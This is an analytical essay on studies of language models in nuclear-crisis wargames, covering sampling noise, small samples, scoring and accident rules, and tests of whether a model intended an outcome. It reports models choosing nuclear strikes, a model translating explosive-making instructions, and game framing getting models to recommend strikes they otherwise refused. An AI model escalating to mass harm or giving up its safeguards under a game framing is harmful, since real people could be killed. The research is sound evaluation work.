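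Even a very low rate of nuclear actions can matter. In the scenario with no incident, only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but its eight nations took nearly 600 actions per run in total, so each run averaged 1.2 nuclear actions. The average doesn't show how these actions were distributed, so they may all have come from a few very violent runs.

Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling may explain some of the outliers. They limited this randomness with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. In the three-word example above, at a temperature of 1, this would rule out a strike, because blockade and posturing already cover 96.5 per cent. The software therefore probably reached the nuclear attacks through a series of fairly plausible tokens, such as a rationale that made an attack seem appropriate,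 rather than through a stray draw of one very unlikely word.

GPT-4-Base also gave reasons that didn't fit its moves. One of its nations wrote "blahblah blahblah blah" as its private reasoning, then increased its military capacities and proposed working with a neighbour. Another recited the opening text of *Star Wars* and started peace negotiations. These don't look like a strategist's decisions. The models with further training gave reasons that read much better, but the software was drawing their tokens at random too. That training may have taught them to deliberate as well as to sound deliberate, but we can't tell from the quality of a rationale how often the model would have made the same move.

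To see whether a model escalates consistently, Rivera and colleagues proposed pausing a game just before it escalates and rerunning that point many times. The same test should be run on GPT-5.2's turn 19.

### When models answer in their own words

A menu can hide variation, because two quite different plans may lead to the same option. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) therefore asked five models to advise the US president in their own words during a crisis with China over Taiwan. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1, compared every pair, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

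They scored each pair with a program that compares meanings, on a scale where identical texts get 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To calibrate the scale, they scored altered versions of other texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. All five models were inconsistent by this standard, and GPT-4 was the most inconsistent.

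This shows that the advice varied, but not that the models varied in how far they would escalate. Shrivastava and colleagues print a pair of GPT-4 answers with an inconsistency score of 0.73, as high as that of the most inconsistent set in the study. The first recommends withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommends a hotline to Beijing, 200 million dollars for automated defences, and permission to use flares or sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia. Both also recommend going to the United Nations and strengthening the same naval task force, and neither recommends an attack. An adviser who wanted to deter China without starting a war could have written either answer. The score can't distinguish between a change of aim and a change in the means of pursuing the same aim.

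The models became more consistent when Shrivastava and colleagues added an incident in which an American ship misfired and killed people on the Chinese side. The researchers suggest that a specific event leaves fewer reasonable responses. If so, a model's consistency depends partly on how open the question is, and a model that responds inconsistently to a vague briefing may respond more consistently to a specific one.

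They also compared the effects of sampling and wording. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 made the OpenAI models more consistent, though their answers still differed in meaning. They then set the temperature to zero and gave each model 20 rewordings of the briefing. The answers varied about as much as at a temperature of 0.2, except GPT-4's, which varied less. Rewording therefore changed the answers, but much less than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. For most models, larger changes, such as moving the crisis to different countries or giving the model a different role, produced about as much variation as a temperature of 0.6 or 0.8. However, a careful adviser might also have had good reason to change the advice after changes like these.

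### What fourteen appearances can show

Payne's tournament contains very few repetitions, which limits conclusions about rare moves. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Claude did not reach Strategic Nuclear War in any of them, and Payne credits it with a "bright red line against total war".

If Claude started a strategic nuclear war at a true rate of *r* per appearance, and the appearances were independent, the chance of its starting none in 14 appearances would be (1 − *r*)¹⁴. At a rate of 19.3 per cent, that chance is 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the record rules out rates above about 19 per cent but is compatible with any lower rate, including zero or one game in six.

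Even this bound is too favourable to Claude. Its two appearances against itself came from the same game, so they weren't independent. In five of the 14 appearances, it never got as far as strategic threats, so those games hardly tested whether it would stop there. Counting only the other nine raises the bound to 28 per cent.

Claude could have launched on any turn, so counting each move gives a sample much bigger than 14, but this does little to lower the upper bound on the chance of a launch per game. Suppose Claude made 200 moves, a little under a third of all the moves in the tournament. None was Strategic Nuclear War, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent per move, or up to a 26 per cent chance of at least one launch over a 20-turn game. This calculation also assumes that moves are independent, which successive moves in one game aren't.

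The comparison with Gemini is weak evidence that the two models differ. Gemini deliberately chose Strategic Nuclear War in one of its 14 appearances, and Claude in none. If both were equally likely to choose it, a single choice in their 28 combined appearances would still have been Gemini's half the time. GPT-5.2's two strategic nuclear wars both came from the accident rule, so they don't show that other models were willing to go that far, although Payne treats them as evidence of this. Researchers would need about 300 appearances without a launch to show with the same confidence that a model's rate is below 1 per cent.

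Small samples can still reveal large differences. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in only one of the six without. If deadlines had made no difference, any nine of its 14 appearances would have been equally likely to be the nuclear ones. Only six of the 2,002 ways to pick nine appearances from 14 include all eight with a deadline, a probability of 0.3 per cent. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-5.2's change of behaviour, whether the deadline or something else in those scenarios caused it.

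### Why randomness does not rule out intention

A model may intend its moves even if they depend on a random draw, since human choice is noisy too. Vera cites research showing that people's decisions vary more when they are tired or drunk. A general who orders an attack after a sleepless night still intends it, even if he might well have held back had he slept.

People also randomise on purpose. A patrol commander whose enemy is planning an ambush may roll a die each morning to choose between three routes. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and it works because the enemy has no pattern to learn. The commander intends to be unpredictable and, once the die has landed, intends to take that day's route. Gemini's output described its unpredictability as deliberate in this way. However, the commander decided to roll the die, whereas the designer of a game sets the temperature, and a model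 with no strategy would also be hard to predict if its options had similar scores. Gemini's account would be more credible if its moves varied more when surprise was useful than when it wasn't.

A choice made by chance can also become an intention afterwards. Someone with two equally good routes home just picks one, then plans the rest of the journey around it. On Bratman's theory, the choice is an intention because of the role it then plays in planning and action, however it came about. A sampled "strike" could become an intention in the same way if the model went on to work out targets, rejected moves that would interfere with the strike and followed up on later turns.

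A sceptic can reply that the model would have continued from any word the software drew, so it is committed only to making its text consistent. A person who says "strike" when they mean "blockade" will correct themselves, because the word doesn't match the view they already held. Researchers can check whether models also correct course after the software draws a word they were unlikely to produce. If a model reliably does so, something other than the draw is guiding it.

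The software draws the token, but the model's scores determine whether a strike has a 3 per cent or a 90 per cent chance. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, the most severe actions tended to come from the same few nations across several models. Orange, which wanted its historic borders back by any available means, was one of them, while Yellow, which was committed to peaceful coexistence, was rarely as violent. Pure noise would have spread the violence evenly across the nations. The pattern shows that the odds depended on the situation, but it doesn't show whether the aims belonged to the model or to the nations it was playing.

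When a move appears in nearly every run, chance is not a good explanation for it. If GPT-5.2 attacked in 18 of 20 replays of turn 19, its true rate of attack would almost certainly be above 70 per cent. The attack would then be predictable, but that would not show that the model intended it. The model playing Napoleonic France in League and Dawson's study invaded Russia every time, apparently because it was repeating history. A move that appears in one run out of thirty may have been fully intended, as the tired general's was, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do next.

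### Runs and wordings together

Researchers need to test several wordings of a prompt and run each one several times. Suppose a model strikes in half of all runs across ten wordings of the same briefing. It might strike half the time under each wording, or always under five of them and never under the other five. A researcher who ran a single wording 1,000 times would find about 500 strikes in the first case. In the second, they would find either 1,000 or none, and would confidently but wrongly conclude that the model always strikes or never does. Running each wording only once would not show whether differences between the answers came from the wording or from random sampling.

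The evidence for an aim is the distribution of moves across all those runs. A model with an aim can vary its methods, as GPT-4 did in its advice on Taiwan, but the methods should serve the same end. How often it uses each method should depend on the facts of the situation and stay roughly the same if only the wording changes. Replays of turn 19 could test whether GPT-5.2 was trying to avoid defeat. If it was, it should usually try some other way to win the territory back in the replays where it is behind but doesn't strike.

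## Whether the model or the game produced the escalation

Replaying turn 19 many times would show how often GPT-5.2 attacks under Payne's rules, but not how often it would attack under different ones. League and Dawson illustrate the limits of repetition with a butcher whose thumb rests on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise weight that is still wrong. They are discussing a model's biases, but a harness can also introduce bias. Its rules may alter moves, reward the more violent side or leave no way to end a crisis peacefully, and the same rules apply in every replay.

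### What GPT-5.2 chose on turn 19

The attack came in a scenario called Regime Survival, with Gemini as the rival. According to the briefing, defeat would mean prison or execution for GPT-5.2's government, and although the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason", a country facing annihilation had to consider all options. GPT-5.2 chose Expanded Nuclear Campaign, 725 on the ladder, and called this "a controlled but decisive matching move" against military targets in the disputed area.

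The accident rule then moved the action up three rungs, past two kinds of strategic threat, to Strategic Nuclear War at 1,000. "Controlled" fairly describes the move GPT-5.2 chose, at least by the standards of this menu, but not the all-out nuclear war that the program recorded.

In four footnotes, Payne nevertheless writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" Strategic Nuclear War. Three concern turn 19, and the fourth a similar accident in another game. In one of the four, he adds that GPT-5.2 described its choice as "controlled" and "limited", which makes the model look either dishonest or unable to tell a battlefield strike from the destruction of cities. He gives the correct account in his main text and other footnotes.

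Payne makes a related mistake in an appendix on whether the models' reasoning guided their moves, writing that GPT-5.2 escalated to strategic nuclear war when it reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". GPT-5.2 wrote those words in a game about mineral deposits, where it chose a tactical strike on a military target.

### How the accident rule works

The rule applies to every action from 125 upwards, starting with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The chance of an accident is 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the player's own rating of the risk of miscalculation. An accident raises the action by one to three rungs and never lowers it, although in a real war a crew might refuse an order to fire or a missile might fail to launch. Only the player affected learns of the accident.

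Even a small chance of an accident on each move makes at least one accident likely over a long game. If each of 18 nuclear-level actions has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance per action it is 60 per cent, and with a 15 per cent chance it is 95 per cent.

In the tournament, accidents happened on 46 turns and in 18 of the 21 games. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, and the final turns could have added at most 42 more. Accidents therefore affected between 15 and 17 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which suggests that the models usually rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Under the rule, a player that rates the risk as high is three times as likely to have its move replaced by a more severe one as a player that rates it as low. Two models could therefore choose identical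 moves and end up with different records because one rated the risk higher.

Payne included accidents to simulate the fog of war, meaning miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. He wanted to see whether a player would tell its rival that an escalation was unintended, and whether the rival could distinguish an accident from an attack, as leaders had to during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Accidents can test this only if the game continues. Two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars came from accidents, and both games ended on that turn, before either side could explain or respond. In one of them, a scenario called First Strike, GPT-5.2 had chosen Final Nuclear Warning, one rung below all-out war.

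Payne acknowledges the rule's effect, writing that "the fog of war, not deliberate choice" pushed GPT-5.2 over the threshold. He also says the result validates an insight of Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, that friction can push events beyond anyone's intentions. But Payne wrote the rule to produce mishaps, so their occurrence in the game isn't evidence of how often they occur in war.

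The accident on turn 19 may not have affected the result. In Payne's list of steps, the program shifts territory first and applies accidents afterwards. If the code follows that order, the attack GPT-5.2 chose had already moved the territory, and the accident changed only the record of what GPT-5.2 did. The code is public, so other researchers can check the order.

### The results without the accidents

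Payne's table of how often each model crossed each nuclear threshold includes accidents. It shows GPT-5.2 reaching strategic nuclear war in 14 per cent of its games, but both cases were accidents. If the table counted only what the models chose, GPT-5.2's figure would be zero, the same as Claude's.

Other figures change less. Replacing GPT-5.2's two accidental peaks with the moves it chose lowers its median peak in deadline games from 900 to about 790. The share of its games that reached the level of strategic threats falls from 36 to 29 per cent, the same as Gemini's. These corrections assume that none of its other peaks were accidental. The corrected median is still far above its median of 175 in games without a deadline, so accidents don't explain why GPT-5.2 escalated more in deadline games.

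Luck also affected Claude's record. Claude's actions came out at exactly 850 ten times. From there, an accident of two or three rungs leads to Strategic Nuclear War. Suppose Claude chose 850 each time, each action had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and the three sizes of accident were equally likely. The chance of avoiding Strategic Nuclear War all ten times would then be (1 − 0.067)¹⁰, or about 50 per cent. So in about half of such tournaments, the same choices by Claude would have led to at least one strategic nuclear war.

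Accidents may also have made the models look more deceptive. For turn 19, Payne lists a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000, although GPT-5.2 had chosen 725. If his overall figures treat accidents the same way, an honest player could appear to have gone further than it announced. By his percentages, actions exceeded signals on roughly 105 of about 650 moves. The 46 accidents could account for up to 44 per cent of these cases. The true share is probably lower, because some accidents would have affected moves that already exceeded the signal or fell well short of it. The dataset records accidents separately, so it should be possible to recalculate the figures without them.

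### What the rules and briefings rewarded

Even without accidents, the models chose many nuclear moves, but the scoring favoured such moves because the side that escalates further gains territory. A lead of five points wins outright. The game also ends if a side surrenders, both sides launch all-out nuclear war on the same turn, or the turns run out, but it can't end in a settlement. A player can propose a ceasefire only through an option that also halts its own military activity and ranks below every conventional move, so a player that proposes one will usually lose territory to a rival that keeps fighting.

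This gives another possible reason, besides those Payne suggests, why no model conceded. The models may have inferred that conceding didn't gain territory. They didn't have access to the scores attached to the moves, but they did have access to past moves and their outcomes, from which they could have worked out what gained territory.

The scoring also made threats effective in a way that real threats are not. When the program calculates territory, it counts strategic threats (850 and 950) as only 350 until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, and in full after that. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was nearly four points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened the other side's cities, scoring 850, while the other copy threatened only military forces, scoring 350. The 500-point gap was enough to win the game. The program awarded the territory because one threat ranked higher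 than the other, so the win doesn't show that the threat frightened anyone into giving way.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. All seven described what the player would lose by failing or backing down, and only one warned that a miscalculation could be catastrophic. In First Strike, the briefing said that hesitation meant "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". This was the game in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on turn 4, roughly as the briefing recommended.

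But other models didn't always follow that briefing. In a First Strike game against Gemini, Claude wrote that it had only moderate confidence in the intelligence about an imminent attack, and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. GPT-5.2 responded to the rules the program enforced as well as to the briefing. Payne mentions early rounds of the same scenario in which the program didn't enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 de-escalated, even though, according to the briefing, survival depended on striking first. Once the program enforced the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose Final Nuclear Warning.

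The concern that games affect escalation is older than language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a 2021 hypothesis by Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames are more likely to lead to nuclear use because they hide the moral consequences of war. Rivera and colleagues also cite Emery's finding that older computer models escalated more than human players. Payne's game is abstract in this way because players face no penalty for civilian deaths.

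### The effect of giving one side a goal

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate because the models in studies by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues had done so. They ran games in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, faced a military crisis over a long-running border dispute. In the first case, the players avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.

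In both cases, the players set their own agendas. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear. Because of this result, they suspect that game objectives, rather than the models' dispositions or training data, caused the escalation.

They stress that their evidence can't settle whether the model or the game produced the escalation. They ran only a few games per case, and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne assigned goals and had players choose moves from a menu, while their players began without assigned goals and wrote their moves freely. They don't know which difference mattered.

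League and Dawson's own three cases give better evidence about goals than the comparison with Payne does. If the players wrote their moves freely in all three, the lack of a menu can't explain why only the third went nuclear. Chance might explain it, depending on the number of runs, which League and Dawson describe both as "just a few runs each" and as a "three-run study". If each case had one run and a single run went nuclear by chance, that run would be in the third case one time in three. Suppose instead that each case had three runs and that only the three in the third case went nuclear. If the objective made no difference, three nuclear runs would all fall in that case only one time in 84.

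Earlier results don't fully support the idea that objectives alone cause escalation. Rivera and colleagues' models escalated in a scenario with no initial conflict, although the nations they played had aims written into their descriptions and the models also chose actions from a menu. In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude escalated much further than GPT-5.2, though both had the same kinds of objective. An objective may be necessary for this kind of escalation but not enough to produce it in every model.

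### An experiment to separate goals from menus

League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Some games would assign goals and others would let the players choose their own. Some would offer a menu and others would let players write their own moves. That makes four combinations, and the existing studies cover three of them, though with different models and scenarios:

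| | Players set their own goals | The game assigns a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | League and Dawson's first two cases: no war | League and Dawson's third case: nuclear use |
| Menu of moves | Neither study | Payne's tournament: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

If the model escalated only when it had an assigned goal, with or without a menu, the goal would be the cause, and the same reasoning would apply to the menu. The model might also escalate only when it had both, or in all four combinations. In the last case, researchers would have to look for the cause in the model itself or in something the games had in common. If the cause turns out to be the structure of the game, League and Dawson write, the earlier studies are "measures of the harness, not the models". With 100 games per combination, a measured rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage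 points, which is small enough to reveal a large effect.

A menu could influence which actions players choose. Ten of Payne's 30 options involve nuclear weapons, so his players read about them whenever they looked through the list, whereas a player writing freely has to think of a nuclear strike unprompted. The order of the options may matter too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research showing that models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list and change their answers when the order changes. If a menu always runs from surrender to all-out war, a model's preference for a position in the list will look like a preference for a level of severity. The benchmark therefore shuffles the answers and repeats each question.

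Presenting a decision as a game can change whether a model is willing to make it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine of their models took part. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the opponent and wins. A model that launches has made a winning move, but it might still refuse to recommend a strike to someone who asked for advice.

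### When another model decides what happens

The experiment would also have to control for adjudication, the process of deciding what a move achieves. With a menu, a program can apply fixed rules to each option. If a player writes "shadow their fleet with two frigates", an adjudicator has to work out what happens next, and the adjudicator may itself be a language model. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and classified the games partly by how much creative freedom players and adjudicators have. Their position paper, *Shall We Play a Game?*, has the same title as Payne's plain-language account. A few seminars at the US Army War College have used language models to speed up adjudication, according to the college's online journal War Room (2026).

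Rivera and colleagues' simulations also used a model, prompted as a "world model", to generate the consequences of the nations' actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Such a model can escalate a game without making a move of its own. For example, it might generate a report that one of the frigates collided with a destroyer, killing three sailors. On the next turn, both players would face a worse crisis than either had chosen, and a forceful response from them would look like their own escalation.

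In League and Dawson's experiment, switching from menus to free-form moves could also introduce a new adjudicator. If the players then escalated more or less than before, researchers couldn't tell whether the free-form moves or the new adjudicator caused the change. Using the same adjudicator for both kinds of move would avoid this problem. Researchers could also give the same set of moves to several adjudicators and compare how severe a crisis each describes.

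### When a government assigns the goal

Any government that used a model in a crisis would also give it goals, since it would be unlikely to let an adviser decide what the country wants. One can therefore reply to League and Dawson that sensitivity to goals is a finding about the model. If a model turns to nuclear weapons when told to settle a border dispute on its country's terms, we learn how it responds to a fairly ordinary instruction. Military researchers already assign objectives in their exercises. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame, set in a conflict between Russia and NATO allies in the Arctic, that tested whether an AI adversary could pursue coherent objectives over several turns while respecting limits on escalation.

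This reply is right that the model's response to a goal matters, and a government should want to know about it before relying on the model. But "uses nuclear weapons when told to prevail and given no limits" is a narrower finding than "tends to escalate", and it suggests that better instructions may be an easier remedy.

The Arctic exercise included limits on escalation, and real orders usually do too. Payne's scoring did not penalize civilian deaths, and League and Dawson don't mention telling Red what a settlement was worth. A model that used nuclear weapons under these conditions may have disregarded the harm of nuclear war, or it may have correctly concluded that the game did not count that harm. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence to the objective saying that no settlement would be worth a nuclear exchange. If the strikes then stopped, the model had probably been pursuing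 the objective as written. Continued strikes would need another explanation.

Researchers could also give the same briefing to human players. League and Dawson recommend comparing AI players with people, and note that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action too. If military officers told to settle the dispute on Red's terms used nuclear weapons as often as the models did, that would suggest the escalation came more from the instruction than from anything specific to language models.

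It also matters whether the briefing set only a goal or also suggested how to reach it. The First Strike briefing recommended nuclear action, so Gemini's launch is weak evidence of what Gemini would have chosen without that advice. In the game about mineral deposits, the briefing set a goal without mentioning nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 chose a tactical nuclear strike, although it chose from a menu that included one. League and Dawson likewise describe telling Red what to achieve but not how, and Red also chose nuclear weapons.

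## How to test whether an outcome was aimed at

League and Dawson's Red used nuclear weapons, but this doesn't show that it used them to get a settlement, since a model that drifts towards nuclear war in any long crisis would leave the same record. One way to tell the difference is to give Red the settlement and see whether it still strikes. If Red strikes only to get a settlement, it has no reason to strike once the settlement is guaranteed either way.

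*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. She would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he could get the money without it. But he would still start it if the car was going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

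### Intention in symbols

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into mathematics. They assume an agent that has beliefs about what causes what, values some results more than others, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. The agent intends to affect the outcomes $O$ by doing $a$ if there is a set of outcomes $O'$, which includes $O$, that meets this condition (in slightly simplified notation):

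$$\sum_k \Pr(k)\,u(w_{k,a}) \;\le\; \max_{a' \in R}\, \sum_k \Pr(k)\,u(w_{k,\,a',\,O'=o'_a})$$

Each $k$ is a way the world might be, and $\Pr(k)$ is the probability the agent gives it. $w_{k,a}$ is the world that results from doing $a$, and $u$ is how much the agent values that world, so the left side is the expected value of doing $a$. On the right, the agent takes an alternative action $a'$ from a set $R$, but an outside intervention gives the outcomes $O'$ the values they would have had under $a$. If the right side is at least as large as the left, the agent no longer needs $a$ once those outcomes are fixed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that no smaller set than $O'$ meet this condition, which excludes irrelevant outcomes.

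Suppose a leader considering a strike values regaining a province at 10, the expected retaliation at −4 and the civilian deaths at −2 (the values are invented). Striking is worth 4 in total, and holding back is worth 0. If the leader could have the province without striking, holding back would be worth 10 and the leader would hold back, so regaining the province is an aim of the strike. If the deaths were going to happen anyway, holding back would be worth −2 and the leader would still strike, so the deaths are a side effect.

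Now suppose the enemy gives up the province only because the deaths break its will. If the same deaths happened without a strike, the enemy would still give up the province, and holding back would be worth 8. The leader therefore intends the deaths as a means, as Bratman's Terror Bomber does.

An agent may also have several reasons to act, each sufficient on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a bomber who wants two people dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one. Suppose a leader values the province at 5, frightening the rival at 5 and the costs of a strike at −4, so striking is worth 6. If the leader is granted just one of the benefits without striking, holding back is worth only 5, so the leader still strikes. The definition covers this case because $O'$ can include both benefits, but a researcher who grants only the province would wrongly conclude that the leader didn't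 want it.

The answer also depends on how we describe the events. In one version of the trolley problem, five people will die unless someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it will hit a man and stop. The person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the man's death if the two are separate variables, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. In Payne's game, where the deaths occur only in the story, anyone who treats the attack and the deaths as one event will conclude that the player intended to kill.

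The reason for choosing an action also depends on the alternatives. A leader may prefer a nuclear strike to doing nothing because the strike would regain the province. If a conventional assault would also regain it, the same leader may choose the strike only to save troops. A test of intention should therefore state which other moves were available.

### Reading intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues found a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which says that an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to affect the matter and that outcome is the best one it considers possible. The definition works for a surgeon whose patient dies, because the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but didn't intend the death. But suppose a program chooses videos to maximise viewing time, and its best possible result is for the user to fall asleep with the app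 running. Under the definition, the program would intend this even if it couldn't make anyone fall asleep.

Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by tying intention to particular circumstances. Their condition has a similar form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{\,Y_\pi|W}\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule for what it does given what it observes, and $\hat{\pi}$ is an alternative policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value and $U$ is what the agent values. The subscript means that, in the circumstances $W$, an intervention gives the outcomes $Y$ the values they would have had under $\pi$. Again, $Y$ and $W$ must be as small as possible. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only in circumstances where it believes its choice makes a difference. If the rival's army abandons the province because of a coup at home, the leader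 hasn't intentionally regained it by striking.

Both definitions depend on the agent's beliefs and values, which are hard to find out for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once the outcome is guaranteed:

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{Y_\pi|W})$$

Here $M$ is the original situation, $M_{Y_\pi|W}$ is the same situation with the outcomes guaranteed, and $\Gamma$ gives the agent's policy in each. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that finds the best policy in every altered situation and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to this ideal for the test to be useful. They admit that the behavioural version is very permissive for systems further from the ideal. For example, it implies that a thermostat intends to warm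 the room, because it turns the heating off when the room is already warm.

The test has been tried on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get him medical help. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

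A third test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But besides guaranteeing that he knew the recipe, the added sentence named the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the recipe until then, or that the word made it weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness.

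### A strike made for territory

The same could happen in a crisis game. Telling a model that an arbiter has awarded it the disputed territory also introduces associations with courts, treaties and peaceful settlements, any of which might make it less likely to strike. Researchers therefore need a control briefing that mentions the arbiter but grants the model nothing important. They also need to compare how often the model strikes under each briefing over many runs, because a single pair of answers may differ by chance.

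Suppose a model strikes in 60 of 100 replays of one turn. Researchers then write three altered briefings and run each 100 times. In the control, the arbiter awards the player a fishing ground that neither side wants. In the second, the arbiter awards it the disputed territory, whatever either side does. In the third, everyone has left the target area except the troops, so a strike would have the same military effect but kill no civilians. Five models might respond as follows (all the figures are invented):

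| | Original | Fishing ground | Territory granted | Civilian deaths removed | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 59 | 9 | 62 | Territory is an aim, the deaths a side effect |
| Model B | 60 | 58 | 8 | 11 | Territory is an aim, the deaths a means to it |
| Model C | 60 | 61 | 57 | 12 | The deaths are an aim, territory is not |
| Model D | 60 | 58 | 61 | 59 | Neither is an aim on its own |
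| Model E | 60 | 20 | 18 | 23 | No conclusion |

Model E strikes less often after any addition to the briefing, so its response to the territory isn't evidence that it wants the territory. Without the control, researchers could mistake it for Model B. Model D may be acting out of habit, repeating a familiar story, or pursuing something that nobody granted, such as frightening the rival. It may also want both territory and deaths, which researchers could check by settling both at once. A model that regretted killing civilians would strike more often once none were at risk, perhaps in 75 runs.

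With 100 runs per briefing, a difference of less than about 14 points between two rates near 60 per cent could easily be due to chance. Model A's drop from 60 to 9 per cent would be much too large to be likely by chance.

The guarantee also has to be believable. The players in Payne's games had often faced rivals that broke their word, and a model that did not treat the award as certain might keep striking to secure the territory. It would be safer to write the award into the game's rules and have the program enforce it. In Payne's deadline games, territory also decided who won. To tell whether a model was aiming at territory or victory, researchers could grant the territory but let something else decide the winner.

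Even Model A's result doesn't show whether the aim was the model's own or President Alpha's. President Alpha would stop striking once he had his territory, so a model that was only playing him would stop too. Researchers could check by running the same briefings with a different leader's profile, either separately or as part of the experiment League and Dawson propose, which varies goals and menus.

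### Measuring how hard a model tries

Researchers can also choose a goal themselves and measure how fully a model pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

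$R$ is the score on the task. The subscript $\pi$ stands for the model's actual behaviour, $\pi_0$ for random choices and $\pi_c^*$ for the best that a model of the same ability could do. In an invented example, random choices produce a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would produce one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm, so its goal-directedness is two thirds. Because the measure is relative to each model's own ability, a weak model that uses its ability fully is rated as more goal-directed than a strong one that uses only part of it.

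To estimate ability, eight models were tested on parts of a task separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong readings. When the models only had to estimate a block's height, they measured it several times. When they needed the height to build a tower, every model took fewer measurements, and most built worse towers as a result. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then went ahead without doing so.

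Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Developers have since replaced the models tested. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that effort is partly a trait of the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but didn't bring it up to its full ability.

This makes restraint in a crisis game harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's mild play without a deadline may have come from a goal of avoiding nuclear war or from too little effort, as when a model measures each block only once. Everitt and colleagues measure effort only towards the goal in the prompt. A competing goal from training, such as avoiding harm or finishing quickly, would lower the score just as a general lack of effort would.

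Arghal and colleagues came close to running the counterfactual test with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the agent collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it did so in only 17 per cent of runs, so the key had mostly been a means of getting through the door. But even without a door, three quarters of the agent's wasted moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. A model might choose a nuclear option on a menu for a similar reason, and some strikes would then continue after the territory was safe.

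A probe trained on the model's internal activity could reconstruct the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An agent may therefore miss its goal because its map is wrong, and a leader who attacks the wrong province may still have been trying to win the war.

The model may not use the map that a probe can read. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity in a single layer, its choice of moves didn't change. It changed only when they altered all the layers together, and only at certain points in the text. They say they have not yet established a causal link between the representations and the behaviour.

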